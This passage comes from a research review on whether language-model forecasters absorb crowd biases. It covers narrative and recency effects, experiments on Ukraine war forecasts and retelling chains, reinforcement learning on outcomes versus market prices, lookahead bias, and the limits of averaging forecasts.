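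A document's position also matters. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) had models choose between conflicting sources. The models were better at following the newest source than the most reliable one, and they generally followed the newest source more accurately when it came later in the prompt. Karkar and Chopra put their news at the end of the prompt, so its position may explain part of its influence.

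Old documents can also change a model's answers. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) describes models that answered correctly on their own but switched to a wrong answer after reading an outdated document. A model that adopts claims from any document will seem biased towards recent news if researchers give it only recent news. To detect a preference for newer information, they need to give it old and new documents of equal quality and vary both the dates and the order.

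The experiments on stock returns fall between these two kinds of test. The prompt supplies the returns, but the model must have learned in training how to weigh them. Gao and colleagues suspect that models learn to extrapolate from financial journalism and investment forums, and they note that changing the prompt didn't remove the bias. Telling Qwen3-32B that it was a sophisticated rational investor raised the weight it put on the latest month's return from 0.39 to 0.43, while explicitly warning it against extrapolation lowered the weight to 0.23.

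A bias that survives a warning could come from either pretraining or post-training, and Gao and colleagues tested only the finished chat model. They acknowledge that human raters who believe in trends could have reinforced the bias. Testing the base model would help separate the effects of the two stages. Researchers could also describe the same numbers to the model as something other than stock returns. If it extrapolated just as strongly, the cause would more likely be a general tendency to continue number sequences than what investors write about shares.

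## Whether models adopt the story that coverage tells

News coverage usually arranges facts into a story, such as an army that keeps advancing or a company in decline. A forecaster with narrative bias gives that story too much weight. The earliest evidence on whether language models do this comes from experiments in which a model retold stories rather than made forecasts.

### Retelling stories

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT play a version of the telephone game, in which a story loses details as it passes from player to player. They took texts from five earlier experiments on people, asked ChatGPT to shorten each one, then gave it the shortened version to shorten again. They registered their predictions in advance, and in all five experiments ChatGPT kept more of the content that people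 tend to keep than of the other content.

| Content that survived better | Compared with | Difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Other negative and neutral statements | 52 points |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange content in myths | Other content | 8 points |
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that don't | 6 points |

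In a story about a girl flying to Australia, ChatGPT was more likely to keep the detail that the man in the next seat had a nasty cold than the detail that she was moved to business class for free. The story also included a man "taking an old woman's bag", which could mean he was helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT interpreted most such ambiguous details negatively, as people had.

Not all of these preferences are errors, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield don't treat them as errors. The threats came from a report on products that a friend was thinking of buying. A good summary for that friend would keep the warning that a running shoe can cause sprained ankles and drop less important statements. Most of the experiments also relied on a single story. ChatGPT treated that story consistently across five runs, but a story with different bad news might give a different result.

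Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that a model has no evolved instincts, so its preferences can come only from its training material, by which they mean text written by people. But ChatGPT, the model they studied, had also been through post-training, and they didn't test a base model or vary the training text.

Nobody seems to have rerun the five experiments on newer models, and related findings about emotion conflict. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* had 1,068 people rate retellings and found that the emotion in them stayed stable. It suggests that retellers may keep negative details while adding new material that balances them. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) cites earlier work in which models, unlike people, strongly preferred factual information.

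In the closest recent test, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed texts through chains of 100 retellings by Gemini 3.0 Flash. The emotional intensity of one social media post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale, and morally charged negative emotions faded the most. This doesn't quite contradict the ChatGPT result, because a summary can still mention a theft but leave out the outrage about it.

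A single retelling removed half of the hedged statements from a short news article about a library renovation, while the name of the city always survived. Familiar arguments also survived better than others when they appeared together. In texts with four arguments about a policy, the chains of retellings kept 25% of the key ideas in the arguments that people find persuasive and 14% of those in the weaker ones. The difference nearly disappeared when each argument appeared alone.

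Other studies also found that models' summaries are less cautious, but their findings on drama are mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that the odds of an overly broad conclusion were almost five times as high in models' summaries of scientific work as in people's. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, tested 27 models and found that their news summaries often had more framing, meaning selective emphasis, than summaries by people. But *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that in summaries of product reviews, the most common change in tone was from positive to neutral.

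Some forecasting systems summarize articles before estimating a probability, so a summary that drops a "might" could make the forecast too confident. However, a model's tendency to keep certain details when summarizing is different from a bias in what it predicts, so testing for narrative bias requires forecasts.

### Forecasting the war in Ukraine

In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) collected about 93,000 forecasts on 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Sixty-five questions were about territory, such as whether Russia would capture a particular city by a given date, and 46 were about diplomacy. The models forecast the market price up to seven days ahead. Three of them were trained on data that didn't include the outcomes, while a fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had training data from after the events.

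The researchers varied what the models could read. The table shows the average error of the seven-day territorial forecasts, compared with assuming the price wouldn't change. Negative numbers mean the model did better.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market description and current price | −5.3% | +3.5% | +12.9% |
| The same, plus a price chart | −4.9% | +2.3% | +5.6% |
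| The same, plus English news but no chart | −1.6% | +5.9% | +16.9% |
| Chart, English news, war map and traders' comments | +1.0% | +15.5% | +19.4% |
| All of this, plus Ukrainian military sources | −1.8% | +12.3% | +15.5% |

When given only the market description and price, the three models overestimated the later price of Russian capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points. When given the full set of English material, they overestimated it by 3.4 points. Polymarket overestimated capture by 3.5 points. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that English coverage moved the models from a more accurate view to the traders' less accurate one.

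These figures aren't directly comparable. The models' 2.0 and 3.4 points are differences from the market price a week later, while Polymarket's 3.5 points are the difference between its prices and what happened. If the later price was also too high, a model 2 points above it was too high by more than 2 points.

The 2.0 points also don't measure what the models learned in training, because the prompt included the price. Every price ends at 0% or 100%, so if Polymarket's prices were 3.5 points too high on average, they had to fall by 3.5 points on average before the questions closed. Some of that fall would have come in the first week, so a model that copied the current price would have overestimated next week's price even if it had learned nothing about the war in training.

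Polymarket's error is uncertain too. Only three of the 65 territorial questions resolved "Yes". If two more cities had fallen, with the same prices beforehand, the average outcome would have been about 3 points higher and most of the 3.5-point error would have disappeared. The researchers' test also treats 382 prices as independent, although many come from the same questions and all concern one war.

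### Why upward revisions were usually wrong

Khandoga and colleagues found that when English material raised a model's forecast of capture, the change was in the wrong direction 64–72% of the time. They compare this with 50%, which assumes that the price was equally likely to rise or fall. But 62 of the 65 territorial questions resolved "No", so their prices eventually went to zero. If prices fell in 70% of weeks, upward revisions chosen at random would be wrong 70% of the time.

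Even in a perfectly accurate market, someone who always predicted a rise could be wrong most of the time. Suppose a city has a 10% chance of being captured within ten weeks. Each quiet week leaves less time for an attack, so the price should usually drift down, with a rare jump if the city is about to be captured. Someone who always predicted a rise would usually be wrong about the direction, but the rises they got right would be large. Their error rate should be compared with how often the price fell across all the weeks in the study.

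The same problem affects the researchers' proposed rule of following the models only when they predict a fall. With this rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash's error was 3.4% lower than the error from assuming no change. The researchers conclude that the downward forecasts contain real information and the upward ones contain the distortion from the news. But a rule that only follows predictions of a fall will tend to do well when nearly every price is heading for zero.

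The study includes three controls, but none of them deals with this problem.

The first control reversed the questions, asking whether Russia would *fail* to capture a city. Sometimes a model's answers to the two versions contradicted each other, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the contradictions favored one direction by 47 to 1. The researchers take this to mean that military news is stronger evidence against failure than for capture. Their labels are ambiguous, but the contradiction they describe seems to be that the model lowered its estimate of capture when asked about capture, and of failure when asked about failure. If so, the wording of the question was part of the cause, which the control was supposed to rule out. We also can't tell from the ratio how many contradictions there were. A better use of the reversed questions would be to check whether the news raises the implied chance of capture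 by the same amount in both versions.

For the second control, the researchers used the diplomatic questions, where English material did no harm and slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's forecasts. So extra material doesn't always make these models' forecasts worse. But to rule out the effect of falling prices, a comparison would need a subject where "Yes" was just as rare and news coverage was not inclined to favour it.

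The third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, knew the outcomes. Its upward revisions were still wrong 72% of the time, about as often as the other models', and Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the news caused the errors, not the models' ignorance. But falling prices would produce the same result, because they make an upward revision equally likely to be wrong whichever model makes it. The English material also did Gemini little harm overall. Its forecasts beat the assumption of no change by 10.4% without the material and by 9.4% with it.

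The shift in the average forecast is better evidence. Each model forecast the same questions on the same dates with and without the English material, so falling prices can't explain why its forecasts were higher with the material. The increases of 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4 for GPT-5-mini are unlikely to be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase of 0.5 points could be. The forecasts were already too high without the material, so adding it moved them further from the later price.

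News stories explain only part of the shift. The English material also included a war map and comments from Polymarket traders, who were also overestimating capture. News alone accounts for about a fifth of the extra error in Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecasts and around 60% in the other two models'.

Khandoga and colleagues also looked for the story in the models' written reasoning. They found "advance into" near mentions of Russia 77 times and never near mentions of Ukraine, and 60 phrases like "if Russia succeeds" but none about Ukraine succeeding. An accurate account of an army on the offensive would also use such verbs. And 37 of the 60 phrases came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose forecasts had the smallest bias (0.35 points without the English material), so a model's wording is a poor guide to the probability it gives.

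### What the Ukrainian sources changed

None of the 16,457 English articles came from a Ukrainian-language analytical source. For the last condition, the researchers added posts from 16 Ukrainian Telegram channels, articles from a defence news site and the Ukrainian military's daily reports of losses. With these sources, the models' overestimate of capture fell by 0.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini and by 0.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

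All three models' forecasts also became more accurate on average, but those improvements could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini still did worse than when they had only the market description and price. On the diplomatic questions, the Ukrainian sources raised the two Gemini models' errors by almost 6%.

This modestly supports reading more varied sources. The researchers deliberately added only channels on the Ukrainian side, so the additions may have balanced one slant with another instead of supplying a more accurate account. Forecasts made from the English material got the direction right 41.5% of the time when they cited Ukraine's General Staff and 57.1% of the time when they didn't. That is only a correlation, and the researchers caution that models may cite a source more often on harder questions. Adding the same amount of Russian or neutral military analysis would help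 show whether the Ukrainian perspective mattered or any extra detail would have had the same effect.

### Vivid scenarios and conjunction errors

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less likely. In a famous psychology question, Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this a *conjunction error*, and it is a simple form of narrative bias because the extra detail fits the story about Linda.

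Models have probably seen this question many times in training. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, gave it to Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe. Jev answered correctly all 500 times, but it was wrong all 500 times on an adapted version about another person, with an average confidence of about 95%.

Across 30 further scenarios, Jev was wrong 54% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen between the two answers at random. But it wasn't choosing at random, since it was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven. It was also right more often when the more detailed answer came second (52%) than when it came first (40%). The scenarios differed in plausibility, wording and language, so the experiment doesn't show that vividness caused the errors.

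Familiarity can also cause the opposite mistake. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the Linda question so that the description said she was active in the feminist movement. The model then had to choose between that fact and her being a bank teller, so the description already contained the answer. The paper uses the response from o1, an early reasoning model, as an example of faulty reasoning.

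When the two options appear together, a reader might also take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist. Asking for the two probabilities separately largely avoids this. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on 50 pairs of events, and the models rated the combined event as more likely in only 0–10% of cases. The same models did much worse at adjusting to stronger evidence, with estimates that failed to rise or fall steadily in 27–47% of cases as the evidence in one direction grew.

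*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) is more pessimistic, calling inconsistency "the rule rather than the exception" when models answer related questions separately. In its hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%.

Random variation alone can lead a model to rate a specific version of an event as more likely than the event itself. Suppose a model's estimates average 30% for an event and 25% for a more specific version, and each answer typically varies by 5 points. The specific version will get the higher estimate about one time in four. To find narrative bias, researchers need to ask many times and check whether the *average* is higher for the specific version, and whether that happens more often when the added detail fits the story.

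Support theory, a psychological account that *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarizes, predicts a related effect, in which listing a possibility's parts makes it seem more likely. For example, people might give a higher chance to "a flood, storm, earthquake or other natural disaster" than to "a natural disaster".

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, checked whether models gave consistent probabilities for overlapping ranges of a share's next return. In one case, a model gave a 40.0% chance of a small fall, 38.3% of a small rise, and 81.7% of one or the other. The first two add up to 78.3%, which is less than the probability given for the combined range. Support theory predicts the opposite, though this is a single example.

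Inconsistency here means how far the probabilities would have to move to fit together. For GPT-OSS-120B, the average was only 0.2 percentage points. Adding a news headline about the company raised it significantly, and irrelevant details could raise it about tenfold, to roughly 2 points. But instructions on how to calculate the forecast also made the probabilities much less consistent. The measure also has no direction, so it can't show whether the headlines made the models too optimistic or too pessimistic.

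One of the Ukraine questions was about an event that is easy to imagine, President Zelenskyy wearing a suit before June 2025. The three models without knowledge of the outcome put the chance at 91–95%, reasoning that he would attend the pope's funeral and that heads of state wear suits to funerals. They expected him to follow this custom even though he had worn military-style clothes as a political statement since Russia's invasion in 2022. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had later information, put the chance at 33%.

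### How much a sentence or an article changes a forecast

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a description of an everyday scene and asked how likely a statement about it was, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In all 15 setups, which included recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the added sentence moved the estimate in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. These shifts were larger than the 7 to 15 points that one sentence produced in OptimismBench, but Jhang does not say whether they were too large.

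Presenting the same information as something "someone said" reduced its effect by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 setups. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the reduction was about 2 points out of 19, which seems little for an anonymous claim. Such a small reduction for hearsay could help explain why rumours in news snippets affected some of the forecasts that Karkar and Chopra collected.

Supporting arguments can have a similar influence. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) compared how plausible models rated an answer with and without a paragraph explaining why it might be right, and found that such explanations sway both people and models.

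Articles may raise a forecast even when they don't favour either side. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions, 15% of which resolved "Yes". Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 33% without articles and 49% with them, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. When the researchers added five invented but balanced articles to each question, the average rose by another 3 to 7 points, depending on the setup.

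Lu and Zhang also report that forecasts averaged 20% when the search found no relevant articles and 46% when it found three to five. But those were different questions, and events that get more coverage may be more likely to happen. The balanced articles are better evidence because they were added to the same questions, and they suggest these models partly treat coverage of a possible event as evidence that it will happen. Telling Qwen to consider base rates, and giving it fewer but more relevant articles, lowered its average to 39%, still far above 15%. These are small, old models, and stronger ones may handle articles better.

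### Learned in training or read at the time?

Khandoga and colleagues use their Ukraine results to split the bias into a part that comes from training and a part that comes from reading. The figures are percentage points above the market price a week later.

| Model | With only the market description and price | Added by the English material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +2.4 |
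| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +1.4 |

On average, this would make training responsible for almost 60% of the bias. But the first column includes whatever the models took from the price they were shown, so the share from training could be much smaller or even zero. Measuring that share would require asking the same questions without the price, and comparing the answers with outcomes on a set of questions where "Yes" was less rare. Waight and colleagues showed in an experiment on Chinese state media that a model can learn a slanted account in pretraining, but they measured its answers about politics, not its forecasts.

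The second column is more reliable because only the reading material changed. The effect of reading also depends on the model. According to Khandoga and colleagues, the two Gemini models share their training data, yet the English material moved Pro's forecasts almost five times as much as Flash's. They suggest that Pro's deeper reasoning amplified the story, though their evidence comes from only this one pair of models.

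Even the second column doesn't isolate the story's effect, because the English material added new facts as well as a way of telling them. Researchers could separate these by writing two articles from the same facts, one about an army that keeps advancing and the other about a defence that keeps holding, and giving each to the same model. If the model's forecasts differed, the facts couldn't explain the difference.

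## Whether training on outcomes removes the bias

Developers can also try to remove a crowd bias by training the model further on questions whose answers they know. In this form of *reinforcement learning*, the model makes forecasts, the developers score them against what happened, and the training makes high-scoring forecasts more likely. This should in principle correct any crowd bias that makes forecasts worse, since the score depends on events and not on what people expected.

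### Rewarding accuracy or agreement

Suppose famous clubs win 55% of a certain kind of match, but the public puts their chance at 65%. The table shows how four possible answers would score.

| Answer | Brier score if the club wins | Brier score if it doesn't | Average Brier score | Squared distance from the public's 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.0225 |
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 | 0.0100 |
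| 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2575 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.4500 | 0.1225 |

A model rewarded for a low Brier score does best by answering 55%, the true frequency. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* when reporting the true probability is the only way to do best on average. If the model is instead rewarded for matching the public's estimate, or a market price that contains the same error, it does best by answering 65%, so it learns the public's error along with the public's knowledge.

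The 55% answer is better only on average, by 0.01. The 65% answer scores better whenever the famous club wins, which is most of the time. Training has to cover many matches before the 65% answer's larger penalties when the club doesn't win outweigh these small gains.

### The training loop

Most studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Collect questions with clear answers, such as whether Southampton will win on a given date.
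2. Give the model only information from before the outcome, and use events from after its pretraining data ends.
3. Have the model write out its reasoning and a forecast several times for each question.
4. Score each forecast against the outcome.
5. Adjust the model so that reasoning which led to above-average scores becomes more likely, then repeat with new questions.

Suppose a model answers 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on four attempts, and the event happens. The rewards (Brier scores with a minus sign) are −0.36, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.09, and average −0.215. The update makes the two higher forecasts more likely and the two lower ones less likely. If the event hadn't happened, the update would have done the reverse. Over many similar questions, these adjustments should bring the forecasts close to the true frequency.

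### Two studies from 2025

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) trained two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 14B, on 9,800 Polymarket questions and tested them on 2,300 later ones. Each model used news summaries to forecast every training question twice, and was then trained toward whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.212 to 0.197, close to the 0.196 of the much larger GPT-4o. Versions trained on randomly ranked forecasts scored 0.214 and 0.212, so most of the gain came from the outcomes and not from exposure to more news.

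Ranking forecasts by closeness differs from rewarding a good Brier score, though, because it ignores how much closer one forecast was than another. This can favour extreme answers. In the football example, the public's 65% is closer to the outcome than 55% whenever the famous club wins, which happens 55% of the time, so the ranking would favour the public's error. The trained DeepSeek model seemed to become more extreme. The share of its forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, and the share above 0.5 rose slightly, from 7.5% to 8.5%.

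In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as the reward. They trained DeepSeek-R1 14B on 10,000 Polymarket questions with news headlines, and later added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated. They used each question only once, in date order. The table shows results on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
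|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably far larger, but remained well behind the market. Combining seven forecasts may explain some of its improvement.

The study also shows that a small detail of training can undo the incentive for accurate forecasts that a strictly proper score creates. The popular method GRPO normally divides each question's rewards by how much they vary. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time and the model's two forecasts are 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 when the event happens and worse by 0.19 when it doesn't, so 90% is better on average. The division makes both differences the same size, so the 100% forecast gets the higher average reward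 because it scores better nine times in ten. With the division, 39.3% of the trained model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it.

In simulated betting against Polymarket, the trained model made $52 on bets costing $433. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model may have corrected a mistake the traders shared, but it may also have exploited slightly outdated prices. The untrained model also made a profit, though a smaller one.

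### Outcomes or market prices as the target

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, argues that the time is right to train forecasters on a much larger scale, and that market predictions should be part of the reward. A model should learn the *hidden probability*, the chance of the event given what was known when someone asked the question. A single outcome is a very poor estimate of this probability, and a market price is usually much closer. The difference matters most for events with few precedents, such as American presidential elections. For common events, outcomes become the better guide as cases accumulate.

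In the football example, the average of 25 outcomes would typically miss the true 55% by about 10 percentage points, as much as the public does. The average of 400 would miss by about 2.5 points. If the public's error were only 3 points, it would take about 275 outcomes to match it.

But Lee and colleagues treat the market's error as noise, which shrinks as more prices are averaged. Averaging doesn't reduce a crowd bias. After 10,000 matches, the average outcome would be very close to 55%, but the average price would still be 65%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, says that the two kinds of reward "trade variance for bias" and lists herding among the errors that prices may contain.

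Lee and colleagues recommend training on prices and outcomes together, because a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) does this for company mergers, giving the market price a weight of 0.3 when a deal is announced and lowering that weight to zero as the deal nears its conclusion. In the football example, a constant weight of 0.3 would produce an average target of 58%, so the model would learn 3 of the public's 10 points of error.

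*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) provides the best experimental case for training on prices rather than outcomes. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated the answers as percentage probabilities. One version of a small Qwen model was trained on the answers. Another was trained on simulated outcomes, so an answer of 60 became 100 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, the version trained on answers got about 75% of problems right, while the version trained on outcomes got about 65%, no better than a model rewarded only for using the correct format. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, they ended up answering 50% to everything.

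These failures may not apply to outcome training in general. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the outcome training used the same division of rewards that can cause overconfidence, which weakens the experiments' results. In addition, Turtel and colleagues succeeded using far more questions.

Levy's successful models learned from the prices of 512 Polymarket questions. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, ended up closer to the market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the score measured closeness to the market price, so a model that reproduced all the traders' errors would have scored perfectly. The experiment shows that models can learn to imitate a market, but it doesn't show that they become better at predicting events.

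Rewarding outcomes can also teach a model to repeat the market's errors if it can look up prices. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models that search the web while forecasting, and they acknowledge that the models can find betting odds and prediction markets. Copying the 65% price in the football example worsens the Brier score by only 0.01. A model whose own estimates typically miss by 20 points would worsen it by 0.04, so the reward would favour copying.

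### Stronger systems

More recent projects have improved on the 2025 results. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on the outcomes of 5,120 questions generated from news. The model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and a Qwen model seven times as large scored 0.211. Training also cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

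Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions that ask for a name or place instead of a "yes" or "no". It had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 test questions. It also became better calibrated on general-knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting.

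*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic's research system supplied the background information. Without that system and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7.

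*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) reported good results without using outcomes as the reward. Another language model, GLM-5.2, graded each stage of the forecaster's research for the quality of its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. The trained model, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions (lower is better). On 126 Polymarket questions it scored 0.147, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the human reference. The untrained model scored 0.221, and a new way of organizing its research improved that to 0.193 before any training.

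Chai and colleagues avoided training on outcomes because a forecast can be right for bad reasons. When they checked 150 attempts at 30 questions, attempts with reasoning errors predicted the outcome correctly about as often as those without. Some of their marking criteria could discourage crowd biases, such as whether the forecaster handles repeated reports properly and weighs competing scenarios. But the judge is also a language model, and if it rates familiar stories as more convincing than they are, training will reinforce that error.

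### How a better score can hide the same bias

These studies mainly report accuracy, Brier scores and calibration. Chandak and colleagues also test whether forecasts are consistent, and Han and colleagues break results down by subject. None of these measures separates famous names from obscure ones, recent evidence from older, or vivid stories from dull ones.

A model's overall score can improve a lot without any change in its popularity bias. Suppose its forecasts are 20 percentage points too high for famous names and 10 points too high for obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. If training lowers every forecast by 15 points, the forecasts will be 5 points too high for famous names and 5 points too low for obscure ones. The average signed error is then zero, but the model still favours famous names by 10 points. The expected Brier score falls by 0.0225, almost as much as the improvement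 from 0.215 to 0.190 in the Polymarket study.

A general adjustment like this is easy to learn. In Mantic's test, a forecaster who answered 18.8% to every question, the share that had resolved "Yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, more than half the untrained model's score. A training recipe in Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* uses only 1,024 questions, and most of the improvement comes in the first pass through them. A model might need only that many questions to learn that most proposed events don't happen. It seems less likely to learn how much to discount famous football clubs, though nobody can tell from the overall score whether it has.

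Comparing the signed errors of the original and trained models, as with base and chat models, would show whether training narrows the gap between famous and obscure names. Both models are scored against the same outcomes, so any change in the gap comes from their forecasts and is easy to measure. It is harder to tell whether the remaining gap is an error, because even with the 1,265 Polymarket questions split evenly between famous and obscure names, luck alone could move the gap in signed error by about 5 points in either direction.

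### Questions that made the news

Outcome training can also create a bias if the training questions aren't representative. Suppose 20 of 100 rumoured mergers go ahead, and newspapers report all 20 but only 20 of the 80 that collapse. A developer who makes questions from those reports will have 20 successes and 20 failures. A model rewarded by Brier score will learn that such mergers succeed half the time, although the true rate is one in five.

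Chandak and colleagues generate questions from articles that already contain the answer, and acknowledge that relying on news makes the selection uneven. Their example question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. It assumes that someone will be confirmed by then, so a model can learn from it who is likely to win but not how often such votes are delayed. *Future-as-Label* reduces this problem by using questions written from articles published before the outcome. But it discards questions that can't be resolved with confidence, and there may be fewer reports to confirm that an event didn't happen.

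A prediction market question about whether something will happen by December can close in June if it happens, but otherwise stays open until December. A set of resolved questions collected in July will therefore contain too many that ended in "Yes". *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* corrects for this in its test questions, but doesn't describe doing so for its training questions.

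Training can't directly correct errors about obscure subjects if the questions hardly ever mention them. According to Chandak and colleagues, all the main platforms have too many questions about American politics, and each has its own speciality, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. FutureWorld balances its subjects, but its training questions are about the next day, and about 36% of them have no available answer when the system checks. Lee and colleagues warn of a problem with dates as well, because a model trained during an economic boom may forecast badly in a downturn.

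### When the model already knows the answer

Training and testing on past events works only if the model doesn't already know what happened. *Lookahead bias* occurs when a model's predictions use information that wasn't available at the time. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) proposes testing for it with outcomes that nobody could have predicted from the information allowed. If a model predicts them reliably, it must be using later knowledge.

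In one test, a model read biographies of candidates in US House elections with winning margins of 0.5% to 2%. The biographies should have been almost useless for picking the winner, but the model was right 70–80% of the time. In another test, a model read transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and listed risks for the following year. The term "COVID-19", which didn't exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of its answers.

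Telling the model not to use later information didn't solve the problem, and neither did hiding company names, since the model could still identify 70% of the companies from what remained. The test reveals a leak when the model succeeds on unpredictable events, but failure doesn't rule one out, because the model may remember other events better.

Lookahead bias could easily hide a popularity bias. Models probably memorize the results of famous teams better than those of obscure ones. A model might appear to judge famous teams accurately on past matches because it has memorized the scores, then overrate the same teams in future matches. Training on memorized matches wouldn't correct the popularity bias, since the model could get its reward by recalling the result.

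Knowledge of later events can also enter through the training materials. Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, even though they had told the model writing them to avoid this. Their model got worse at forecasting when they trained it on questions with these leaks, and improved when they removed the leaks before training. They also took articles from fixed monthly archives, because web pages can change after publication and today's search rankings can reflect what happened later.

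The problem is harder to avoid when a model learns from example forecasts written by a teacher that knows the outcome. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) used this method and removed 512 of 4,420 examples because they contained future information. Removing these and some other faulty examples raised the trained model's score from 38.1 to 42.4. Even in examples without future information, the teacher could select evidence that fits the known result, and so teach the model to see events as more predictable than they were.

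FutureWorld avoids leaked outcomes by using events that haven't happened yet. Each evening, its models forecast the next day's events, and the system collects the outcomes a day later and uses them to update the models. Over eight days of training, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated. The same setup, without access to betting odds, would suit a test for popularity bias, since the results couldn't already be in any model's training data.

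## Whether combining forecasts removes the bias

Averaging the forecasts of several models takes less compute than retraining one to change its predictions. It can't remove an error that all the models make in the same direction, but it reduces the rest of the error by an amount we can calculate with a little algebra.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose each of *k* models misses the true probability of an event by the same bias *b* plus a further error that varies from model to model. The further errors have mean zero, variance *v* and correlation ρ between any two models.

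Averaging the forecasts leaves *b* unchanged, because the average of *k* copies of *b* is still *b*. The further errors add up to a total with variance *kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)ρ*v*, and dividing the total by *k* divides its variance by *k*². This gives:

expected squared error of the average = *b*² + *v* × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) ÷ *k*

Suppose the models overrate famous clubs by 10 percentage points and their other errors are also typically 10 points. Then *b*² and *v* are both 0.01.

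| Models averaged | Squared error if ρ = 0 | Squared error if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 3 | 0.0133 | 0.0167 |
| 10 | 0.0110 | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0151 |

Even with 100 independent models, the shared bias keeps the squared error at 0.01 or above. If the models' other errors are correlated, the limit rises to *b*² + *v*ρ.

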